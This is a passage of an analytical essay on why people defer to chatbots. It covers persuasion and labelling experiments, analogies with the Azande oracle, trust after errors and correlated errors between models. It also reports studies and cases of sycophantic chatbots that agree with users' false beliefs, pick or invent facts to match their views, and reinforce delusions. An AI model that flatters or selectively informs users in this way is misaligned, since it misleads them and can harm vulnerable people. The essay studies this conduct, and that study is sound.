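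The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as practically unimportant, and a statistical test showed that the label's effect was smaller than that.

This is strong evidence that such a label does little, but weak evidence about whether AI has special authority, because between 98% and 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one. If AI does have some special authority, the group without a label was already responding to it.

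The drop to 6.3 points shows that what people believe about a speaker can matter a lot. Boyer's theory would predict this drop if people defer to sources that seem to have no stake in the answer. But the researchers had told all three groups that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People who knew this still moved by about 13 points, so they didn't need to think the chatbot was disinterested to be persuaded. The third group also learned that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal, which is a good reason to doubt anyone's honesty. The researchers disclosed the position, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered.

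Directly warning people that the chatbot was politically biased had a smaller effect in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, for example about the benefits of rent control. Before the conversation, some of them read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning, which added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

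In both experiments, people who received the warning also argued back more. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, but its replies depended on what people wrote, so the conversations probably differed. Some of the drop in persuasion may have come from people's counterarguments rather than directly from their lower trust.

### What the null results rule out

The experiments with human labels count against the idea that people find an argument more convincing simply because an AI made it. They also count against the claim that AI as a whole has charisma, since a technology people regard as extraordinary should have been more persuasive than a policy expert. The labelled-partner experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion, because people asked the "AI" for more verdicts but their views shifted no further.

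The same results don't show that the speaker's authority is unimportant, because a policy expert has authority too. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a "yes" moved the woman's belief 40 percentage points further when she thought the source was right nine times in ten than when she thought it was right six. An experiment comparing an AI with a careers expert would show none of this difference if she thought both were right nine times in ten. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their labels combined the type of author with a claim of expertise, and they suggest that future studies vary the two separately.

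An average can also hide opposite reactions. If half the participants moved 5 points further because the speaker was an AI and the other half moved 5 points less, the average difference would be zero. There are signs of such a split. Older participants in the policy experiment were about 3 points less persuaded by an AI's message than by the same message from a human, while Landrum and colleagues' medical sceptics tended to favour the AI.

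Finally, participants in the experiments had no history with the chatbot or author, whereas the woman had used her chatbot for a year. If its authority rests on its record with her, or on her attachment to its particular persona, a label on a message from an unfamiliar source would not reproduce it. The null results are therefore almost no evidence against the more personal version of the charismatic view. They don't test automation bias well either, because the experiments measured how much people's views shifted but not whether anybody checked the claims.

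The learning view fits the results most easily, because it predicts no difference when two sources seem equally reliable and make the same argument. It can also explain why people who saw only a verdict gave more weight to an algorithm than to another participant, if they expected the algorithm to be more accurate. But the studies rarely measured how accurate people thought each source was, so this explanation is partly a guess.

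### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Jones and colleagues note that earlier studies of persuasion by language models had not systematically varied the AI's stated or observed accuracy. Yuan and colleagues designed an experiment to fill part of this gap, for stated accuracy, by having participants choose between contradictory answers from an AI and a human. So far they have completed only the preparatory stage, in which they had 100 people judge general-knowledge statements and selected 28 of the statements for the main experiment with 180 people. They also ask participants how sure they are of their first answer, and expect those who are less sure to revise it more often. Certainty matters because a label might have no effect on people with firm opinions but a large effect on undecided people, including many who ask a chatbot for a decision.

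Their design can show whether people side with an AI described as more accurate as often as with a human described the same way. Researchers would need to vary more than accuracy to separate all four accounts. Participants could first answer a question and rate their confidence, then read a fixed reply and answer again. The reply would come from an unfamiliar AI, a human expert or the chatbot that the participant normally uses. Some participants would learn that the source is right 60% of the time on similar questions, and others that it is right 90% of the time. The researchers would also vary whether the source stands to gain from the answer, and whether the reply gives reasons or only a verdict. Everyone could check the answer by spending a little extra time, and the researchers would record who did.

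They could avoid deceiving anyone by using replies that the AI systems and the expert had all independently endorsed, so that every label was true. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* similarly suggests choosing human advisers whose recommendations match the AI's.

If users are learning from a good record, stated accuracy should strongly affect how much they defer, especially when answers come without reasons, and the type of speaker should matter little once accuracy is the same. If chatbots gain authority as oracles do, people should defer more to a source with nothing to gain, even when its stated accuracy is no higher. The charismatic view predicts that people will defer most to their own chatbot, even though others are just as accurate. If users stop checking machines, they should check the AI's replies less often than the expert's, and they should no longer defer more to the AI when the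 researchers make everyone check.

This would work for questions with known answers, but for a question like the woman's, nobody can honestly say that a source is right 90% of the time. Researchers could instead tell participants how many earlier users were glad, a year later, that they had taken the source's advice. This measures accuracy less well, since people often come to approve of choices they can't undo, but it is closer to the record a person might use when choosing whom to ask.

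## What happens to the authority after a visible error

Suppose the chatbot told the woman with the letter of resignation that her savings would last seven months, but she divides them by her monthly spending and gets five. The four accounts predict different reactions once she sees the error.

If chatbots gain authority as oracles do, a user who notices an error will look for something that spoiled the answer, such as a badly worded question, and ask again. If she follows the chatbot as people follow a prophet, she may forgive a slip in arithmetic but stop following it after repeated failures. A user who had stopped checking answers would usually miss the error. If she noticed it, she might check the next few answers and then stop again. A user who trusted the chatbot because of its record will trust it less, to the extent that the error is evidence of unreliability.

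That reduction can be very small. If she has checked 200 of the chatbot's answers over the year and found 194 of them right, one more mistake lowers its record from 97% to 96.5%. For someone who has checked only five answers, all of them right, the first mistake lowers it from 100% to 83%. A long-standing user whose trust barely changes after an error may therefore be reasoning well, and her steady trust doesn't show that she reveres the chatbot.

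### How the Azande explained a wrong verdict

The poison oracle of the Azande sometimes contradicted itself or turned out to be wrong. *When Rituals Fail* (Hong, 2025) quotes Evans-Pritchard's list of eight explanations the Azande gave for this. Someone might have gathered the wrong kind of poison, kept it too long, used it improperly or broken a taboo. Witchcraft or sorcery might have interfered. The ghosts or the owners of the forest where the poison creeper grew might have been angry. An error could even count in the oracle's favour. Evans-Pritchard wrote that if the oracle went wrong only when some mystical power interfered, this "shows how accurate are its judgments when these powers are excluded".

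Horton (1967), in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, used the Azande to explain why people in some societies don't question their basic theories. He quoted Evans-Pritchard's observation that they tested the oracle keenly and explained its failures ingeniously, but always in terms of the same beliefs. Horton thought this was because they knew of no alternative. He called this predicament "closed", and that of scientific cultures, where people know that other theories exist, "open". In a closed predicament, he argued, giving up the established beliefs seems likely to bring chaos. When a missionary told an Ijo man in Nigeria to throw away his gods, the man asked whether the missionary's God really wanted people to climb a tall palm tree and then let go.

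Chatbot users can turn to a search engine, a friend or another chatbot, so by Horton's reasoning a chatbot's authority should be more fragile than the oracle's. But this contrast may be overstated. Geschiere notes that Evans-Pritchard's book presents witchcraft and oracles as a system that brought order to Azande society, whereas recent studies of witchcraft emphasise uncertainty and disorder.

### What an excuse costs

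Hong thinks many scholars have exaggerated how well such beliefs withstand failure. He argues that each failure weakens them slightly, even when people have an explanation ready, and supports this with a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let *h* be the probability a person gives to the claim that a procedure works, and let *a* be the chance, if it does work, that nothing interfered on this occasion. After a failure, her new probability that the procedure works should be

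h × (1 − a) / (1 − a × h)

A failure always lowers her confidence below *h*, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose she is 95% sure that an oracle works. If she thinks something interferes with four consultations in five, *a* is 0.2, and a failure lowers her confidence only to about 94%. If she thinks something interferes with one in ten, *a* is 0.9, and the same failure lowers it to about 66%.

A person who constantly makes such excuses can go on believing in the oracle, but she has little reason to let its next verdict settle a question. If something spoils four yes-or-no consultations in five, and a spoiled verdict is right half the time, the oracle will be right only 60% of the time, even if it works perfectly otherwise. By Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example, a "yes" from a source that reliable should raise a belief from 30% to only 39%.

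Some failures are too dramatic to excuse. In the 1840s the Millerites, an American religious movement, expected the world to end on a particular date. When it didn't, many left the movement. Hong also cites reports of communities that beat or executed rainmakers who had failed to bring rain. These cases fit Weber's theory of charisma, as the case of the disillusioned spiralists did.

### Failures that nobody hears about

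Hong argues that divination can survive even if every failure weakens belief a little, because people rarely hear about one another's doubts. They forget failures or keep quiet about them. Many doubters go on taking part out of habit or caution, and their neighbours mistake this for belief, so each doubter thinks she is the only one.

Hong and Zinin, in *The psychology and social dynamics of fetal sex prognostication in China*, measured how much written records leave out. They chose predictions of a baby's sex because guessing is right about half the time. They found 114 such predictions, most based on dreams, in historical Chinese texts. Over 90% of those in dynastic histories, encyclopedias and local gazetteers were recorded as accurate. If half of all predictions had really failed, the writers must have left out about nine failures in ten or turned them into successes. The twelfth-century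 scholar Lü Zuqian recognized this kind of omission, remarking that people had probably made tens of thousands of divinations in the period covered by one famous chronicle, which recorded only some tens of successful ones.

The bias appears in spoken recollections too. When Hong asked Nuosu villagers in southwest China to recall such predictions, they also reported about 90% successes. But a practice may persist even without biased reports. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* describes an experiment in which an inefficient practice survived because people found it appealing.

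Posts about chatbot fortune-telling show some of the same bias. Lin and colleagues found that 34% of posts expressed surprise that a prediction had matched reality, and they suspect that social media feeds make such stories more visible. But under-reporting of failures can't explain much of users' trust in a chatbot's code or arithmetic, because they see those failures themselves. It better explains their trust in advice on careers or marriage, where they hear about most outcomes from others.

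### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists once thought that people were less forgiving of machines' mistakes than of other people's. In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Participants also lost confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

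None of the four accounts easily predicts that people would abandon the better forecaster after seeing it make an error. Users who learn from a source's record should have kept it, and users who treat an algorithm as an oracle should have made excuses for it. People may have expected a machine to be perfect, and so taken a single error as a sign that it was broken. If so, the effect should be weaker for chatbots, since many users already know that chatbots make mistakes.

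Logg and colleagues point out that writers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general, but it concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. Even then, people don't always abandon it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users have much more control than this, because they can object to an answer, add a detail or ask for another answer. Chatbots can also apologise for an error, which the algorithms in the 2015 paper couldn't do.

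### Trust in chatbots after an error

More recent studies of chatbots find a milder reaction. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how information invented by chatbots had affected their trust. About half (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a slight fall and 31% a significant one. Some in the last group had apparently not known that chatbots invent things until the survey showed them an example. Their reaction fits the learning view, because users learn more from discovering a new kind of error than from seeing another example of a familiar one. But users reported these changes themselves, and their behavior may have been different.

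Some users make excuses for the chatbot, much as the Azande did for their oracles. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's reactions to different types of chatbot error. After a factual error, people blamed the user's input or behaviour in about 12% of responses, said the AI had lacked the necessary information in 11%, and expressed a complete or lasting loss of trust in 9%. After an invented answer, they blamed the user in only 4% of responses and expressed such a loss of trust in 18%. In another 20%, they said their trust would depend on how the AI performed in future, which is the right response on the learning view.

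A user who blames her question for a chatbot's mistake is sometimes right, since a chatbot may well give a poor answer to an ambiguous request. She can check by rewording the question. If the mistake persists and she still blames her wording, she is explaining away the chatbot's error as the Azande explained away their oracle's errors.

People can only react to errors they notice. In *Critical or Compliant* (2025), participants read a model's step-by-step reasoning, which sometimes contained planted errors. Those who spotted an error reported markedly less trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. This fits automation bias, but it could also be that people who already distrust a model read its reasoning more carefully and so notice more errors. The order of events was clearer in the experiments by Jones and colleagues,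 where reliance on the assistant fell only after participants saw evidence that it had been wrong.

Trust can also recover. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that a social chatbot could repair trust by correcting its own mistake. Participants came to see the error as an honest one caused by incomplete information rather than incompetence, although some still trusted the chatbot less than before. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a robot that broke participants' trust. By the end, average trust had returned to 7.89, close to its earlier level, when the robot explained itself, but only to 6.21 when it didn't.

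It is hard to say whether such a recovery of trust is reasonable. A person who admits a mistake risks embarrassment, which is partly why we believe her. A chatbot takes no such risk when it apologizes, and its explanation may not match what went wrong in its computations. Better performance is stronger evidence than an apology, and people seem to treat it that way. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites research on robots in which a demonstrated improvement raised trust above its original level, while words alone did less.

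### Whether distrust spreads to other topics

There is little direct evidence on whether an error about one subject lowers trust in a chatbot on others. Many participants in the *Calibrated Trust* survey said that their trust depended on what was at stake. One said they would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about. If everyone behaved like this, chatbots would not be treated as oracles on the questions that matter most. But people sometimes misjudge their own habits, as did the donors who underestimated how often they asked for verdicts.

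How far distrust should spread depends on the error. The mistake about the woman's savings has little bearing on whether her manager will change, but it undermines the advice to resign, because seven months of savings was one of the reasons for it. She could give the chatbot the correct figure and ask again. If it still tells her to resign in March, for the same reasons and with the same confidence, she should wonder whether her savings ever affected its answer.

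### Asking again, or asking another model

Li and colleagues found that people who used DeepSeek for fortune-telling often submitted the same birth details in separate chats to see whether the readings matched. The Azande would have needed a great many chickens to test their oracle this way. Many of the DeepSeek users were disappointed. "Not accurate, three tries, three different answers," one wrote. Another said that the first reading had been close to a human diviner's and the second had been the complete opposite.

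These users were right to be suspicious. A chatbot normally generates its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Matching answers prove much less, because a chatbot can repeat the same error.

Other users blamed the prompt or a miscalculated birth chart. Li and colleagues compare the complaints about charts with the Azande's excuses for their poison oracle, because both protect belief in the oracle, which here is *Bazi*. But the complaints don't protect DeepSeek, which users can replace as the Azande would a bad batch of poison, without giving up the oracle. When one user hesitated after getting two different readings, another replied, "Try it again with GPT." This supports the oracle view of *Bazi*, but suggests that these users saw the chatbot as a replaceable instrument. It also counts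 against the charismatic view, since a devoted follower wouldn't switch so readily.

By late 2025, users were comparing DeepSeek with Gemini, ChatGPT and Doubao, another Chinese chatbot. One person concluded that career and wealth predictions "should be accurate" because three models roughly agreed. Another pasted DeepSeek's reading into Gemini, which rejected all of it. When the user showed DeepSeek the rebuttal, DeepSeek accepted it, and the user decided that Gemini knew slightly more. But a model may accept a confident objection whether or not it is right.

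### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is often like that of two witnesses who read about an event in the same newspaper. It is much less convincing than agreement between witnesses who saw the event separately.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has four possible answers. If their mistakes are independent and their wrong answers are random, both will be right 64% of the time and they will give the same wrong answer only 1.3% of the time. When they agree, they will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong 15% of the time, and in 90% of those cases they give the same wrong answer. Both will then be right 75% of the time, and they will share a wrong answer 13.5% of the time. When they agree, they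 will be right only about 85% of the time, which is only slightly better than one chatbot alone.

Real models resemble the second pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so comparing only the best chatbots doesn't avoid the problem.

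*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

If the woman asked three chatbots whether to resign, their responses would all depend on her description of her job, so none would take the pension into account if she left it out. Disagreement would be more useful than agreement, because it would show that the answer was less obvious than the first chatbot had made it sound.

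### Following users for a year

Most of these studies measure trust within a single session or ask people to remember how it changed. Li and colleagues call for research that follows users over time, which could also help distinguish between the four accounts. Researchers could ask regular users to answer a set of factual and personal questions every month, before and after consulting their usual chatbot. They would rely on the mistakes the chatbot naturally made on the factual questions, rather than planting any, and point these out to a random half of the users. They would give some of these users an excuse for the mistakes, such as an ambiguous question, and show others a running count of the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Over the following months, they would record how far each user's answers moved towards the chatbot's, and whether the user checked its answers, reworded questions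 or switched to another model.

If users base their trust on the chatbot's record, those with the longest experience should react least to a single error, and its count of right and wrong answers should matter more than any excuse for the error. If they treat the chatbot as an oracle, the excuse should protect its authority even when rewording the question doesn't fix the mistake. If its authority is charismatic, it should survive small errors and then collapse after a failure that the user cares about. If users defer to it out of inattention, they should check more for a week or two and then return to their old habits, even if the errors continue.

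The personal questions would be especially informative, because nobody can show a user that the chatbot was wrong about whether she should leave her job. If users who were shown mistakes on other questions came to rely on it less for personal ones than users who were shown none, their distrust must have spread from those mistakes.

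## When the chatbot repeats the user's own view

The woman with the letter of resignation could notice that the chatbot had the wrong figure for her savings. If it agrees with her too readily, nothing looks wrong, because she gets the answer she expected. Suppose she writes that she is leaning towards leaving, and the chatbot replies that leaving makes sense. The reply is evidence for leaving only if the chatbot would have been less likely to give it had leaving been a bad idea.

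Sycophantic models often fail this condition. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of two questions to a chatbot, one asking whether films are getting longer and the other whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either. The paper cites a 2025 study by Wang and others in which users' messages included a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families went along with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across families. The usual explanation is that developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

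### Three agreements

Suppose the woman is 60% confident that she should leave. She puts her view to the chatbot three times, in different words, and it agrees each time. She assumes that it is four times as likely to agree if she is right as if she is wrong. If the three agreements are independent, then by Bayes' rule she should multiply her odds by four for each one. Her odds rise from 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 96, so her confidence should be 96 / 97, or about 99%.

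If the chatbot would have agreed with her in either case, its three replies are not evidence about her job. Each agreement multiplies her odds by one, so she should still be 60% confident.

Many real chatbots fall in between. A model that agrees with 63.7% of wrong beliefs can be at most 1 / 0.637, or about 1.57, times as likely to agree with a right one, since it can't agree more than 100% of the time. Three agreements from such a model would raise her confidence to 85% at most. Even 85% is too high, because replies in the same conversation are rarely independent. Once the chatbot has said that leaving makes sense, it will probably say so again.

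A chatbot that sometimes flatters her and otherwise answers honestly will disagree with her only when it is answering honestly, so its disagreement is still informative. If its honest answers are four times as likely to oppose leaving when leaving is wrong as when it is right, a single "stay" should lower her confidence that leaving is right from 60% to 27%, however often the chatbot flatters her.

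### A simulated user and a flattering chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer exchanges of this kind. Their user wonders whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
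2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

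The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false claim, which they call a "catastrophic delusional spiral."

The first simulated user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. She almost never spirals if it is, but she spirals in half of all conversations if every reply is sycophantic. Spirals are significantly more common even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic. Each report for the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so her confidence rises from 50% to 99% once those reports outnumber reports against it by 12. The chatbot supports whatever she says, and she voices one side more often as she grows surer of it. It has no goal of misleading her, and many simulated users became equally certain of the truth.

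A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, also misled some users. It misled users less often than the sycophantic chatbot did at every setting, so false information alone doesn't account for the result.

### Flattery with true facts

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true facts. Spirals became less common but did not disappear.

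A truthful chatbot can still mislead a user by leaving facts out. Suppose vaccines are safe, but the user has said they are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would report a fact that points towards danger 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot with two facts to choose from can report such a fact whenever at least one of them points that way, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. That is slightly more often than the 60% the user would expect from an impartial chatbot if vaccines really were dangerous.

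### Users who know about the flattery

The user in these simulations reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot picks its facts without regard to what she has said. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her but doesn't know how often. She estimates how often from its replies while deciding whether to believe the claim.

She spiralled much less often. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she could easily detect the flattery and learned little from the replies. When the chatbot was also limited to true facts, it misled her more often than the chatbot that could invent them. The researchers think this is because selective truths are harder to detect.

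Spirals must be rare for such a user. To get from 50% to 99%, she needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and she will see such evidence for a false claim at most one time in 99. So she can spiral in no more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the degrees of sycophancy she thought possible. The alarming rates are for a user who is wrong about the chatbot, although the paper's title mentions "Ideal Bayesians". Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when so many people use chatbots.

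The model also assumes that the simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. Most people also have a doctor, a sister or a newspaper, so the model best fits those who have withdrawn from other people, as some users in the reported cases did. Another assumption is that the user states an opinion in every round. If she asked an open question instead, a sycophantic chatbot would have less indication of which view to repeat.

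Real users don't always discount flattery once they suspect it. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but carried on. Chandra and colleagues also cite several studies in which some people became more sceptical after detecting sycophancy, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

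### A number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, the user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot generates examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes these for a fair sample of the world. Suppose 100 people are each 60% confident that they should leave their jobs, and 60 of them tell a chatbot that they should leave while 40 say they should stay. If the chatbot gives each person many examples that fit what they said, 60 will end up nearly certain that they should leave and 40 nearly certain that they should stay. Average confidence in leaving is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing, although each person feels much better informed.

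To test this, researchers had 557 people play a game based on a classic psychology experiment, in which they had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, and GPT-5.1 then gave them a new sequence. The researchers varied GPT-5.1's instructions.

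| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, with no special instructions, did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. It could leave a wrong guess in place using only correct examples. The sequence 8-10-12 fits the true rule, but it also fits the narrower guess "goes up by two", so it can't show anyone that this guess is wrong. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of people found the rule.

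People's confidence rose much less than the model would predict. Of the 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers up to 20, only 8 go up by two each time. Someone who believed the chatbot was choosing at random should therefore treat 8-10-12 as overwhelming evidence for the narrower rule. Participants' confidence rose by only 5 points, so they probably either gave this evidence far less weight or were already fairly sure. The game was also short and had little at stake. Among people who saw random sequences, 16.1% dropped out before the final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

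### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as one of these posters and read an AI reply that took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people whose AI agreed with them rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points.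 Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment for the version published in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

These differences probably overstate the effect of agreement. In the live chats, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.04-point difference is therefore between approval and condemnation, and some of it may come from people who felt worse after the chatbot criticized them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better comparison, an AI that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

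Cheng, Lee and colleagues also found that the agreeing AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it. This resembles the selective chatbot in the simulations. A user who hears only a well-argued version of her own side of a quarrel can become more confident that she was right, even if nothing she hears is false.

Political opinions respond similarly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with disagreeing ones had the opposite effect. When the researchers separated the facts the chatbots offered from the validation, they found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes,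 while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

### Whether the agreeing chatbot seems objective

An agreeing chatbot could mislead people in this way only if they thought it was independent of them, and many apparently did. In the experiments on personal conflicts, participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or free from bias about as often as others described the critical AI that way. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic AI 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

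Rathje and colleagues found that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased, though both kinds took a side. This fits poorly with the oracle view, which predicts that unwelcome answers will seem more credible. People seem instead to judge a chatbot's impartiality by whether it agrees with them.

Users who trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them aren't necessarily vain. In the model by Collins and colleagues, someone who is sure of her position on gun control should suspect a source that argues against it, just as she would suspect a thermometer that read 30°C in the snow. But if her messages have already revealed her position to the chatbot, its agreement is no evidence that it is reliable. A user who overlooks this will trust the chatbot too much and become too confident in her opinion.

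Users may also be used to agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated chatbots with different personas on five-point scales. The objective persona scored 3.66 for respect, and the most sycophantic one scored 4.47. Ratings of the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones, so a chatbot that agrees less than usual may seem rude.

### Reports of "AI psychosis"

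The phrase "delusional spiral" comes from reports about people such as Torres and Brooks. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, which collects such reports, has documented almost 300 cases, and that journalists have linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths. Many writers call these cases "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, points out that this term is a description, not an established diagnosis, and that the reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

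RAND researchers analysed 43 cases and described how conversations with AI had reinforced delusions. Some users believed that "their interaction with AI was with the universe or a higher power". Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* puts the number at 49 and says about half of the people had earlier mental health conditions. RAND's full report, *Manipulating Minds*, says most had such conditions and a minority may have had none. Its leading hypothesis is that a sycophantic chatbot and a vulnerable user strengthen each other's statements in a loop, but it calls the evidence for this sparse and uneven.

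The analysis relies on previously documented cases, so it can't show how common the problem is. Dramatic stories reach journalists and doctors more easily than mild ones, and nobody documents the user who tells a chatbot about a strange idea and then drops it. The analysis also can't show what would have happened to the same 43 people without a chatbot. Psychosis often begins with a search for explanations, so the illness may lead to the long conversations as well as result from them.

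Hospital records give a better idea of how common AI psychosis is. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". Three raters read the notes of patients with psychosis. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 215,712 people received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The raters classified 28 people as having AI psychosis, or about one in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, and 17 patients with psychosis had used one without apparent harm.

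In 64% of the 28 cases, the chatbot made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely set off new ones. But 61% of these patients were having their first psychotic episode, so the existing symptoms often weren't part of a long-standing illness. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in this early phase are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

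Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. This is consistent with sycophancy being the cause, but nearly two years of the study period also came after the release, and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout. The search covered a single hospital and could find only patients whose clinicians had written something about AI, and the rating system had not been clinically validated.

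A Danish search produced similar numbers. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes how researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. Delusions worsened in 11 of them, or about one in 4,900 of all the patients whose notes were searched. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such notes became more frequent over time. Chatbots may be harming more patients, or clinicians may have started asking about chatbot use.

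The chatbot's part is hard to isolate in individual cases. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient with new-onset psychosis, but say it is unclear how often chatbots induce psychosis and how often they aggravate an existing problem.

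### Authority or confirmation

A chatbot can act as an oracle only when the user has a question for it to settle. Someone who is already certain of a delusion has no such question, so the chatbot's agreement only confirms what he believes. Most of the Vanderbilt cases look like this, and so do many of the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues thought Claude could distort users' beliefs.

Someone who lets a chatbot decide for her will also accept its answer when it disagrees with her. People do sometimes change their minds when a chatbot disagrees, as the political experiments and the earlier ones with conspiracy believers showed, but the facts it offered seem to have been the main reason. When Rathje and colleagues let people choose between chatbots, they preferred the one that agreed with them. A person who consults only advisers who agree with her is using them for support and still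 making the decision herself.

So the evidence suggests that people with firm views have them confirmed by a source they wrongly think is independent. This can happen even if they don't revere the chatbot and still think about what it tells them. They may weigh its facts carefully and overlook only how it chose them. This is closest to the learning view, except that here the learning goes wrong. A good record on factual questions makes the problem worse, because it gives users a reason to take the chatbot's next agreement seriously.

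The two exceptions are spiralism and some of RAND's cases, in which people thought they were in touch with a higher power. In both, people may have deferred to the chatbot on much else. The reports rarely show whether the people in RAND's cases held this belief before the chatbot spent months agreeing with them or came to it as a result.

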